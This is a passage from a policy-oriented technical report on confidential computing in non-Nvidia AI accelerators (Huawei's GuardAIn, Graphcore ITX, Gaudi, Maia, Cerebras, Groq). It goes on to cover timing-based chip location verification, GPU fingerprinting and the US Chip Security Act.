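The team built its prototype on an Ascend 910A by changing the firmware, the driver and the software that connects the chip to PyTorch, a common programming framework for AI. The changes came to about 2,000 lines of code. The prototype does not implement the whole design.

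| Part of the design | Status in the prototype |
|---|---|
| Encryption and decryption on the AI CPUs | Ran on the chip |
| Locking the host out of memory | Ran on the chip |
| Task attestation | Ran on the chip |
| Model owner | Emulated by a server that already shared a key with the chip |
| Root key, measured boot and key exchange | Described in the design, but not in the account of what the team built |
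| Public key infrastructure | Assumed |
| One model spread over several chips | Discussed but not built |

The tests covered GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, and versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama with 7 to 13 billion. GuardAIn generally slowed the Llama models by less than 0.1 per cent. It slowed GPT-Neo by 16 per cent with an input of 50 tokens (word fragments) and by 0.9 per cent with 2,000. The percentage falls with longer inputs because the model's computation grows faster than the encryption work.

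Loading a model is slowed more. GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 per cent longer to load, an increase of only about 0.17 seconds. Changing the host's access to a 7-billion-parameter Llama model took about seven seconds when the chip handled memory in small pages. Larger pages reduce this to microseconds per gigabyte.

For training, the model owner compiles the steps that calculate answers, calculate corrections and update the weights into one fixed plan, so that the chip can check all three. Training slowed by 0.16 per cent for NanoGPT, a language model with 162 million parameters, and by far less for ResNet-152, an image classifier. Because of the cost, the team did not train a large model.

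These are good results for a single chip with a single customer. GuardAIn does not support several customers on one chip, and the 910A's 32 gigabytes of memory cannot hold even a 13-billion-parameter model with a long input. The symposium reviewers' concerns included the small models and the inability to share a chip. They also noted that Huawei would not release the code, so the work would be hard for outsiders to reproduce.

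### What firmware could add to the Ascend 910A

GuardAIn is the most direct evidence so far that a chipmaker can add much of confidential computing to an accelerator after selling it, without new silicon. By changing only firmware and software, GuardAIn made an existing accelerator lock out the host, decrypt a model and check each task.

But the firmware relied on hardware the chip already had: general-purpose cores that could run encryption, a memory management unit that the host could not control, and a secret in the fuses to distinguish the chip from an imitation. Dhar and colleagues think the design could extend to other accelerators that work through lists of tasks, including GPUs and TPUs, though they concede that some would need hardware changes.

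Encryption is also too slow for the links between chips. The AI CPUs encrypt at most 6.1 gigabytes (about 49 gigabits) per second, and only about 1.6 gigabytes per second with larger pieces of data. The link between two 910A chips carries 480 gigabits per second, roughly ten times the best encryption speed. Chips that constantly exchange parts of a model would therefore spend much of their time waiting for encryption. Dhar and colleagues conclude that this case needs dedicated encryption circuits, which an update can't add. Chips that each run a whole copy of a model avoid the problem, but the largest models don't fit on one chip. For a regulator interested in those models, GuardAIn only partly passes the no-new-silicon test.

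### Who holds the keys, and which algorithms Huawei uses

Huawei signs the official firmware for Kunpeng, and in GuardAIn the manufacturer signs Ascend's firmware with its own key. A foreign government that wanted a new function on Ascend chips could hardly count on Huawei's cooperation, given Chinese objections to tracking features in AI chips. Huawei also programs the chips' root keys, so a verifier abroad would have to decide whether to trust a Chinese company's statement that a key is genuine.

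GuardAIn encrypts models and data with AES-GCM, the same standard method that AMD uses on its GPU links, but with a 128-bit key. Dhar and colleagues do not name the algorithm used to sign the firmware.

China's national cryptographic standards, the SM algorithms, include SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing and SM4 for encryption. Kunpeng can speed up these algorithms inside confidential virtual machines, which Huawei recommends for secure databases and cryptographic computing. Kunpeng's management system also supports the Trusted Cryptography Module, China's counterpart to the TPM. These features show that a Kunpeng server can meet Chinese requirements for customers' data and boot measurements, but they do not show that Huawei signs Kunpeng or Ascend firmware with SM2.

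If a chip's fixed boot code can check only one kind of signature, a firmware update cannot change the algorithm for that first check. Later boot stages could use a different algorithm, and a verifier outside China would need software that supports it.

### The Ascend 950 and later chips

Huawei's newest accelerators belong to the Ascend 950 series. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) describes a 950PR card with up to 112 gigabytes of memory, aimed at the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the input. The Ascend 960 should follow in the last quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The published speed and memory specifications do not show whether these chips have a device identity key, support SPDM or include any part of GuardAIn.

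Starting with the 950, all of Huawei's AI processors will rely on UnifiedBus, the company's own interconnect. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* reports that Huawei has opened the specification for version 2.0, which can connect more than 10,000 accelerators in one system. Outsiders can therefore check what protection the specification provides for, but they can't tell from it whether a particular chip implements that protection or whether its operator has turned it on.

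The new link, UnifiedBus, could also affect Kunpeng's protection. Huawei's *Introduction* to confidential computing on the newer Kunpeng 950 describes virtual machines based on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, the successor to the TrustZone approach. These virtual machines can include PCIe devices, and Huawei's *PF Passthrough* describes the same kind of controller on the PCIe bus as before. That controller can protect an Ascend 950 card in a PCIe slot. If an Ascend 950 exchanges data with its host or other accelerators over UnifiedBus, that traffic bypasses the controller, and Huawei would need an equivalent barrier there.

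## What is known about Cerebras, Groq, Microsoft, Intel and Graphcore chips?

The British chip company Graphcore worked with Microsoft to build circuits for confidential computing into an accelerator before manufacture. The two companies described the design in detail, though they tested a prototype. Some years later, Huawei's researchers added confidential computing to a finished chip by changing its firmware. Less is known about the other chips. Intel documents secure boot for its Gaudi accelerators, and Microsoft has mentioned confidential computing on its first Maia chip without explaining it. The designs of Cerebras and Groq machines are much better known than their security features.

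### How Graphcore's trusted IPU worked

Graphcore calls its accelerator an Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The GC200 model has 1,472 small cores, each with its own memory beside it, and receives programs and data from a host over PCIe. In *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who controls all the host's software and the factory, and can tamper with traffic on the bus. They trust Graphcore's design and the inside of the chip packages.

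Their IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) add three pieces of hardware:

- The Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), a separate microcontroller on the board, is the root of trust. It generates its own secret when it first starts, so not even the manufacturer knows it. From this secret it derives DICE keys, with which it signs attestations.
- A "trusted mode" shuts the host out of the IPU's memory and settings. The only way to leave this mode is a reset, which erases the memory.
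- Four encryption engines between the bus and the cores encrypt and decrypt data with AES-256-GCM at the full speed of the bus.

Suppose two hospitals want to train a model on their combined patient records, using a rented server that neither of them trusts. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The model's developer compiles the training program on a trusted computer, encrypts it and writes a manifest describing the job. Each hospital encrypts its records with its own key. All three upload their files to the server.
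2. The host asks the CCU to start a TEE. The CCU puts the IPU into trusted mode, erases its memory and measures its settings.
3. The CCU signs a report containing these measurements, a hash of the manifest and the fingerprints of all the participants' certificates.
4. The developer and the hospitals check the report. If they accept it, they send their keys to the CCU in a form the host can't read, and can then go offline.
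5. The CCU loads the keys into the encryption engines, and the IPU trains the model.
6. The IPU encrypts the finished model with a key that only the agreed recipients can obtain.

The host still delivers every block of data, so it could send the wrong one without breaking the encryption. If a core requests block 8, for example, the host could send block 5, which is genuine and would decrypt correctly. The core can detect the swap because each block carries a number and the compiler has already fixed the order in which every core reads its blocks. When block 5 arrives instead of block 8, the core raises a security alarm.

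This defence works because Graphcore's compiler plans the entire run in advance, including every data transfer. The IPU program contains this schedule, which leaves little for the host's driver to schedule. On the Ascend chip, the host instead sends the accelerator a list of tasks, so GuardAIn needed a separate protocol to check that list.

Firmware signing is a weaker point. The CCU's second-stage firmware holds the key that gives the card its permanent identity, so a malicious version could use that key to certify a false measurement of itself. Secure boot is supposed to block such a version because it would lack Graphcore's signature, but the attestation is then only as trustworthy as whoever controls the signing key. Vaswani and colleagues suggest creating the identity keys in the fixed boot code instead, but this would add complexity to code that can't be corrected later.

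### What it cost, and what became of it

The circuits took up less than 1 per cent of the GC200's area and required no change to its cores or memory. To measure the effect on speed, the team trained three sizes of the image classifier ResNet on a standard set of 60,000 very small pictures, using one IPU at a reduced clock speed. With ITX on, the largest model took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, a slowdown of 3 per cent, while the smallest slowed by 58 per cent.

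The paper's headline figure of less than 5 per cent therefore holds for the largest model but not the smallest. Almost all the extra time was spent loading keys into the engines, which Vaswani and colleagues attribute to unfinished firmware. Encrypting the data accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the overhead. They expect the start-up delay to be negligible in training runs that last days or weeks. That is plausible, because loading the keys takes no longer for a long run, but they didn't test one.

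A confidential virtual machine with 48 AMD processor cores was 13 to 17 times slower than the protected IPU on the same models. This was the commercially relevant comparison because customers who wanted a TEE at the time had little choice but to run without an accelerator.

The prototype left out some of the design's protections. The CCU was outside the IPU, and someone with access to the board could attack the unencrypted connection between them. Links between IPUs were also unencrypted. The software handled only one IPU and skipped a planned check of the program's hash after decryption. The team had not yet tried to break the hardware. In their survey, Wang and colleagues credit Graphcore with complete attestation, but the evidence comes from a board that Graphcore did not make for sale. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that "significant work remains to turn our work into production". It is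 unclear whether Graphcore ever sold a system with ITX.

The GC200 chip contains most of the security feature, including the encryption engines, but a card without the CCU cannot use the feature because it lacks the protected secret on which the scheme depends. A firmware update could not supply that secret safely.

### Intel's Gaudi and Microsoft's Maia

Intel documents secure boot for its Gaudi chips but not attestation. It enables secure firmware by default on Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3, and a fuse makes the setting permanent. An administrator can also raise the minimum firmware version stored in the fuses, which permanently blocks older releases. On Gaudi 3 this takes a single command from the host. On Gaudi 2 someone must first switch on power to the fuses through the server's management controller, a precaution against a program on the host burning them by accident or design. Intel's sample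 status report shows a minimum version of 0. Until the owner raises it, the chip would presumably still load an old signed release with a known flaw, and an owner who disliked a new function could go back to firmware without it. A companion Intel guide covers secure boot on the host, which allows only signed drivers to load. The firmware guide does not mention a device identity key, attestation or encryption, so an outsider has no documented way to learn what a Gaudi chip is running.

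Microsoft designs Maia for its own cloud, Azure. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft MAIA 100 AI Accelerator for Azure* (2024) reports that Microsoft listed "confidential compute capabilities" for the first chip, Maia 100, at the Hot Chips conference in 2024, but gives no details. For its successor, Microsoft's *Maia 200* attributes security to integration with Azure's control plane, which is an operator-level feature. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a much longer account of the chip's architecture, mentions no security hardware. Microsoft has two roots of trust that it could use with Maia, but it is unclear whether it uses either. One is Caliptra, which Microsoft helped to create. The other is Cerberus, which Microsoft's *Project Cerberus* describes as a separate security chip whose identity traces back to a Microsoft certificate and whose measurements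 can be used to validate the firmware of the host and all its peripherals. Cerberus could protect a Maia server without any change to the Maia chip.

### What changes when the memory is on the chip

Most large accelerators keep a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras put much more memory on the same piece of silicon as the cores. Vaswani and colleagues point out two security benefits. Data moving between a core and its memory never leave the chip, so need no encryption. Reading this memory always takes the same time, so the chip doesn't need caches or prefetching, both common sources of side-channel leaks.

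The drawback is capacity. Groq (2024) lists 230 megabytes for its first-generation chip, NVIDIA gives 500 megabytes for the newer Groq 3, and Cerebras' *Prospectus* (2026) gives 44 gigabytes for the WSE-3. A model with 31 billion parameters needs 31 gigabytes for its weights alone if each parameter takes one byte. Storing them would take at least 135 first-generation Groq chips, 62 Groq 3 chips, or one WSE-3.

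| Accelerator | Memory on the chip | Devices needed for 31 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Groq, first generation | 230 MB | 135 |
| Groq 3 | 500 MB | 62 |
| Graphcore GC200 | About 900 MB | 35 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 1 |

On-chip memory removes the exposed path between a processor and its memory, but for Groq and Graphcore it adds many paths between chips, and an attacker can try to intercept data on the cables connecting them.

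### Cerebras and the single large device

A Cerebras processor is an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into many chips. The WSE-3 has 900,000 cores and comes inside the 1.8-ton CS-3 appliance, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). One identity key could cover computing power that would otherwise be spread over many chips, each with its own key.

Chip-level and server-level protection are also harder to separate with the wafer. Converge Digest describes the CS-3 as a fully integrated appliance with its own power delivery and cooling, so a buyer could hardly move the wafer to an ordinary server, as they might a Trainium board. A root of trust elsewhere in the appliance would therefore usually stay with the wafer, although a skilled technician might still be able to bypass it.

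This applies only when the model fits on the wafer. For larger models, Cerebras emphasises weight streaming in its stock-market filing, according to Converge Digest. The weights stay in a separate storage system called MemoryX and flow to the wafer as needed, while the activations, the intermediate results a model produces as it runs, stay on the wafer. A network called SwarmX connects several CS-3 systems. An attacker could then try to steal the weights by tapping a cable or breaking into a storage server, without attacking the wafer. To prevent this, Cerebras would have to encrypt the data all the way to the wafer, and a verifier would have to check the storage servers as well.

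Newer machines have more such links. *Cerebras Systems*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra, reports that the CS-4 began shipping in the third quarter of 2026 and puts three wafers in one rack.

The evidence about Cerebras's security features is indirect. Cerebras has advertised for a *Hardware / Low Level Security Engineer* to "drive secure boot, measured boot, and attestation strategies" across its infrastructure. The company evidently wants these features, but the advertisement doesn't establish that any machine already has them. Much of the job concerns the host's operating system and firmware, so the protection may be at the server level. Cerebras's manuals and patents may contain more evidence.

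### Groq and the problem of many chips

Groq calls its chips language processing units, or LPUs. The first generation's specifications list 16 links to other chips and a PCIe controller but no security features. This is weak evidence that the chips have none, because specification tables mostly cover speed and power.

A customer who spreads a model over 135 LPUs needs to know that all of them are genuine, since a single fake could copy the layers placed on it. Even if they are all genuine, a recording device on a cable could collect the data passing between them, so the customer also needs either encrypted links or trust in whoever guards the room.

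Encrypting those links would take a lot of circuitry. According to NVIDIA, a Groq 3 chip exchanges up to 2.5 terabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. One of Graphcore's encryption engines handled 16 gigabytes per second, so each Groq 3 would need about 156 of them, compared with four in the GC200. This is only a rough guide, since engines made on a newer manufacturing process could be faster. Groq's compiler schedules every transfer between chips in advance, and encryption could fit that schedule if it always added the same delay.

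### Are Groq's newest chips still non-Nvidia?

On 24 December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its technology for running trained models. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would join Nvidia. Groq would remain an independent company and keep its cloud service.

Nvidia now sells Groq's newest chip, the Groq 3 LPU. It buys the chips from Groq, builds them into racks of its own design and supports them in its CUDA programming platform, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). Nvidia is also developing LPUs itself. The rack, called Groq 3 LPX, holds 256 LPUs and belongs to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the rack was in full production. Groq plans to install these racks in its own cloud.

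Groq 3 LPX is therefore best counted as an Nvidia product with a chip from another supplier, while the first-generation GroqChip remains a non-Nvidia accelerator. A regulator would care more about which company can sign the LPU's firmware than about this classification, but Nvidia's technical description of the rack does not specify that.

The arrangement has not visibly given the LPU the security features of Nvidia's GPUs. NVIDIA's description covers the chip's cores, memory and links at length but doesn't mention secure boot, attestation or encryption, and neither does ServeTheHome's report on the engineers' conference talk. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* says that each tray of LPUs also has an Nvidia networking device, either a BlueField-4 or a ConnectX-9. The ConnectX-9 supports attestation through SPDM, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based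 Reference Measurement Sharing*. A customer could use this to check the network card, but not the LPUs in the same tray.

Nvidia designed the LPUs to run each model jointly with its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the prompt and handle the attention layers, which relate each word to those before it. The LPUs calculate other layers, including the "experts" that hold most of the weights in many of the largest models. The two kinds of chip exchange activations for every token. Even if the GPUs ran in a confidential mode, much of the model would still be on the LPUs, which have no documented protection.

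Some data also leave the LPUs' on-chip memory. Each tray has up to 256 gigabytes of ordinary memory outside the LPUs, and up to 128 gigabytes more attached to its host processor. Traffic between the LPUs and GPUs passes through an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the manufacturer can rearrange after sale. If the FPGA has enough spare capacity, Nvidia might be able to update it to encrypt this traffic. Encrypting the direct links between LPUs would still require circuits in the LPUs themselves.

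## Could these chips prove which chip they are and where they are?

An accelerator with a device identity key can in principle prove which chip it is and where it is in one exchange. As in any attestation, a server sends the chip a random number and the chip signs it, but here the server is in a known place and times the reply. The signature shows which chip replied, and the reply time limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

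*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares this method with the alternatives. According to the paper, GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but researchers have faked its signals for about $200, and the signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Locations inferred from internet addresses are also easy to fake. Timing is much less precise than GPS, with errors of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but it is harder to cheat and probably needs no new hardware in the chip.

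### How a reply time limits distance

IAPS calls the timing servers landmarks. The host relays the messages between the landmark and the accelerator. After checking the signature and the chip's certificate, the landmark calculates the greatest possible distance:

d ≤ v(T − s) / 2

T is the time from sending the number to receiving the signature, and s is the shortest time the chip could take to sign. T − s is therefore the most time the signals could have spent travelling. Their speed, v, is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The formula divides by two because the signals travel both ways. If T is 12 milliseconds and s is 2, the signals travelled for at most 10 milliseconds, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres.

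A dishonest owner can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than signals can travel. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a nearby chip on a congested line. To show that a chip is outside China, an exporter needs a landmark close enough to the chip that the circle of possible locations around the landmark doesn't reach China.

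IAPS gives an example with real network measurements and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip sending it must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the chip cannot be there. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. That limit doesn't rule out China, so an investigator has a reason to look further.

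### Why a slow security controller matters

IAPS's example leaves out the chip's signing time. Suppose a chip 1,000 kilometres away takes 50 milliseconds to sign, which is plausible for a small security controller. The signals travel for 10 milliseconds, so T is 60 milliseconds. If it is certain that no chip of this model ever signs faster than that, the landmark can subtract all 50 milliseconds and get the right distance.

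But the owner might be able to speed up the controller, for example by raising its clock rate. Unless this can be ruled out, s has to be zero. Each millisecond of signing time that cannot safely be subtracted adds 200 / 2 = 100 kilometres to the limit, so the 50 milliseconds add 5,000 kilometres and the limit becomes 6,000 kilometres. For the chip in Tokyo, the limit would grow from 933 to 5,933 kilometres, and the circle would include Shanghai and Beijing.

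A different protocol could reduce the problem by moving the slow signature before the timing starts. In a design document with no named author, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the chip proves its identity while setting up an encrypted connection. The landmark then takes a series of timings, typically 20, and uses the fastest. If the accelerator itself holds the key for that connection, it can answer each timing message with a message authentication code, which takes far less computation than a signature.

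If the host holds the connection key instead, the landmark measures the distance to the host, and the accelerator could be in another country. Most accelerators cannot handle the protocol directly, so the unsigned design has the ordinary processor do it. To guard against a distant accelerator, the design allows the processor only to relay messages that the accelerator has signed. This adds the signing time back into the measurement, unless the accelerator's firmware can produce the faster codes.

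### How an owner might beat the clock

Some schemes narrow the estimate of a chip's location by measuring how long internet traffic usually takes between known places. An owner can defeat them by renting dark fibre, an unused strand in an existing cable. Traffic on that strand avoids the usual detours and congestion, so the chip appears closer than it is. IAPS estimates that a strand costs between $100 and $1,500 per mile per month.

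The formula above is less vulnerable to this trick because it already assumes a straight fibre with no congestion. Even over such a fibre, a signal from a chip in Shanghai would take 6.8 milliseconds to reach Osaka, so the calculated limit would correctly include Shanghai. To make the limit wrongly exclude the chip's location, the owner would need a medium faster than fibre, such as a radio or laser link.

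A landmark could allow for such links by calculating the distance limit from the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond. But in a moderate amount of experimenting, IAPS found that chips that are where their owners say they are would then fail often, perhaps more than half the time. For example, the limit for the chip in Tokyo would rise to 1,400 kilometres, which just reaches Shanghai. Putting a landmark closer to the chip would fix this.

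IAPS thinks that several dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips are outside restricted countries, and that this would cost less than $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and arguing that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It still considers timing the best method when inspectors follow up the leads, and recommends that a certified third party run the servers. This would avoid the conflict of interest a chipmaker has when it checks its own customers.

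An owner can also switch a chip off or disconnect it. The landmark then gets no reply, which may mean smuggling, a fault or a resale. Under the unsigned design, owners would therefore have to report resales and retired chips.

### Which chips have the necessary parts?

The method needs five things:

- a device identity key that the owner cannot copy
- a command that lets software send the chip a random number and get back a signature
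- a signing time with a known minimum
- a list of genuine chips' certificates, preferably with the buyer and the approved country
- landmarks near the places where the chips should be

Anyone can build the landmarks without the chipmaker's help. An update cannot supply the identity key. The table compares what vendors document for the first two requirements and lists what a timed reply would locate.

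| Accelerator | Identity key | Way to request a signature | What the reply would locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | Root of trust on the chip | SPDM over PCIe, with suitable firmware | The TPU |
| Google Trillium | Probably in Titan, on the board | Google's internal systems | The board |
| AMD MI455X | DICE, device-level | SPDM | The GPU |
| AMD MI350 series | DICE, platform-level | Certificates available through Redfish; signing command unclear | Probably the baseboard |
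| AWS Trainium2 | None documented in the chip | NitroTPM, for the virtual machine | The server |
| Huawei Ascend 910A | Fused key in the GuardAIn design | Key exchange in the same design | The chip, if Huawei adopts the design |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | None documented | None documented | Nothing |

Microsoft's Maia and the machines from Cerebras and Groq also have no documented identity key. Graphcore's prototype had one in a microcontroller on the board.

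The MI455X and Ironwood come closest to being able to prove their identity and location, and what they lack is mostly administrative. AMD and Google would have to publish certificate chains and record which chip went to which buyer. It is unclear how long either chip takes to sign, but the maker or a buyer could measure this by sending the signing command several thousand times. It is harder to establish a minimum signing time that a determined owner cannot beat, and doing so requires knowing how the controller works.

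The last column matters most for the MI350. If its identity belongs to the baseboard, an owner could remove the eight GPU modules, sell them abroad and leave the baseboard powered on in the approved country. The landmark would still get quick, genuine replies. The check would also need the board to report which modules are plugged in, and that report would be trustworthy only if each module had its own key.

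IAPS wrote in 2024 that AMD's GPUs "likely" include a security processor that could handle location checks after a firmware update. That now looks right for the MI455X, but AMD has not documented an identity key for the MI300X.

Even if every Huawei Ascend chip has the fused key in GuardAIn's design, a foreign landmark would need certificates from Huawei to use that key.

### Can a NitroTPM signature identify a Trainium chip?

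As AWS documents it, a NitroTPM signature can't prove which Trainium chip is in use or where it is, because AWS's hypervisor produces the signature on behalf of a virtual machine. When a customer stops an instance and starts it again, the instance may move to another server with different Trainium chips, and its NitroTPM moves with it. Two signatures from the same NitroTPM can therefore come from servers that have no chip in common.

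Timing the signature would still put an upper limit on the server's distance from the landmark, provided that the hypervisor is genuine. Any Trainium chips assigned to the instance are in or next to that server. The timing could therefore show that an AWS machine is near Dublin, for example, but not whether a particular thousand chips that AWS exported last year are still there, which is what an exporter or regulator needs to know.

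AWS could add this information without new silicon. The Nitro Controller could read each Trainium chip's serial number at start-up, and AWS could include the numbers in a signed statement. But altered firmware could report a false number, so the statement would be only as reliable as the Controller's checks on that firmware. The Controller's own TPM is a physical chip and could identify the server, but not the accelerators.

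### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has gone further than the other chipmakers. In December 2025 it confirmed to Reuters that it had built software to indicate which country its chips are in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Customers would choose whether to install it. The software uses the GPU's confidential computing features and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said it was about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell, which has better attestation features than earlier generations.

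Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service Nvidia announced at the same time, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest. A program on the host collects data about each GPU and sends it to Nvidia. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, the GPU also signs measurements of its firmware, and an Nvidia service checks them against reference values daily or on request. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* shows that the result includes the nonce used for that check. Chips already in use can therefore perform the identity and signing parts of a location check.

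The location part is less certain. Nvidia does not mention timing in its launch article, which says the service groups machines by the physical or cloud location under which the customer enrolled them. A dishonest customer could give a false location, so this grouping does not prove where a machine is. Hopper GPUs can join the service but cannot use its attestation, even though Hopper has an identity key. The obstacle seems to be the service's support for Hopper, since Nvidia said in 2025 that it was considering location software for older generations too.

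US Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia can do more than it admits. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, quotes him recalling that the company replied, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster is a sponsor of the bill in question and says Nvidia put nothing in writing, so his account alone proves little. The working attestation service is better evidence that chips could prove their identity. Neither shows how well the timing check on location would withstand a smuggler.

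### What Google already knows about its own machines

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips and other chips in its data centres for security purposes. The claim comes from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, and Google did not respond to a request for comment.

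The claim is plausible, because Google keeps a database of Titan identities and its control plane decides which machines may join its network. But Reuters does not describe the method, and a company that owns the building can track a chip by recording which rack holds it, without timing anything. The report therefore shows that an operator can track a fleet of TPUs, but not that a TPU could prove its location to someone who distrusts Google, or that the tracking would work for TPUs in a customer's own building.

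Google also publishes a registry of its confidential hosts, according to Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation. When an Intel processor attests a confidential virtual machine through TDX, the evidence includes a certificate with a number unique to that hardware platform. Anyone can look up that number in the registry with a single web request to learn whether the machine belongs to Google.

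Flashbots wanted this because an attacker with physical access to a server can break a TEE's protection, so a customer needs to know that a machine is in a professional data centre and not, in Flashbots' phrase, "someone's basement". The registry shows whose machine it is but does not by itself establish which country the machine is in. Its entry is also only as reliable as Google's inventory.

Flashbots describes the registry as covering Intel processors, so it would not cover the AMD hosts that TPU 8tx uses. Even in a server with an Intel host, the registry's evidence would identify the host, not the TPU. Still, the registry is a working example of the certificate list that location checks need, and Google could publish a similar list for TPUs without changing the chips. A landmark could then use the list to confirm that Google made the TPU, and the timing to limit where it could be.

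### Could a physical fingerprint replace the key?

Everything described so far depends on a key staying secret, and a well-equipped owner might be able to extract it from the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes identifying a GPU by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing.

Their program makes the GPU's many processing units race to increase a shared counter. The units reach it in a slightly different order on each GPU, and the program records that order over many rounds as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. A landmark would later send the chip one of those seeds and compare the result with the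 recorded fingerprint. It could use each seed only once, because the owner could store the answer and reuse it.

Tee and Happel tested 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each GPU ten times with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and the other two as checks. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time. When they used the better match from two checks, accuracy was 100 per cent, and the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 98.5 per cent.

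This result is promising for telling 24 chips apart, but an exporter might have to distinguish hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves to another data centre. Registering enough seeds for one check a day for a year would occupy each chip for about two hours and twenty minutes, at eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run.

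The running time is a more serious problem for location. If an owner can make the program 1 per cent faster, perhaps by overclocking the chip, they save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide another 2,900 kilometres of distance. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner must not be able to speed up or simulate the fingerprint. For now, the technique could support an identity check, but its timing is too imprecise to show which country a chip is in.

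The method should carry over most easily to AMD's Instinct GPUs, which also have many similar processing units that can compete for a shared counter. TPUs are less suitable because they have a few large cores and their compiler fixes much of the timing in advance, so there are fewer races whose outcome depends on small physical differences. Chips from Groq and Graphcore have even fewer such races because their compilers schedule entire runs.

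A TPU fingerprint might instead use differences in memory timing or in the links between chips. An earlier technique, *DRAWNAPART* (2022), distinguished otherwise identical devices by the speeds of their GPUs' execution units, so a fingerprint doesn't have to rely on a race for a counter. Google would have the best chance of finding a suitable signal because it has low-level access to the hardware. Tee and Happel tested only the H200, so their accuracy figures are not evidence of how well a TPU fingerprint would work.

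### Would the US Chip Security Act cover these chips?

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced AI chips with a mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion. It was not yet law in early December 2026. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that senators would add it to the annual defence bill by amendment.

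By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) cited a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed including a group of chip bills in the final defence bill. His support makes passage more likely, but negotiators can still change or drop the text.

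The Act would not necessarily require timing. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft amendment from July of that year, lists several acceptable mechanisms:

- periodic audits at the buyer's site
- periodic certification by a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips
- location checks through a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves

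*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's 2026 version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. That wording favours firmware and software over new silicon. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund, the text states that it does not require a kill switch.

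The bill's scope does not depend on whether a chip is a GPU. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says that Cotton's original bill covers chips in export classes 3A090 and 4A090. Class 3A090 defines chips mainly by their computing performance, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Google's and Amazon's recent accelerators and AMD's Instinct GPUs are fast enough to qualify. The later House text uses the term "covered integrated circuit product", which does not single out GPUs either, but its reach will depend on the definition in the final law.

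The burden would differ by company. The House version applies to chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one. Google and AWS might satisfy it for their own foreign data centres by certifying that they still control the machines, if Commerce accepts this option. AMD usually gives up control when it sells a GPU, so it would need audits or landmarks, as would Google and AWS for TPUs and Trainium systems that foreign customers run themselves. Ascend chips that Huawei makes and sells within China are not US exports, so the Act would give Huawei no reason to add location checks to them.

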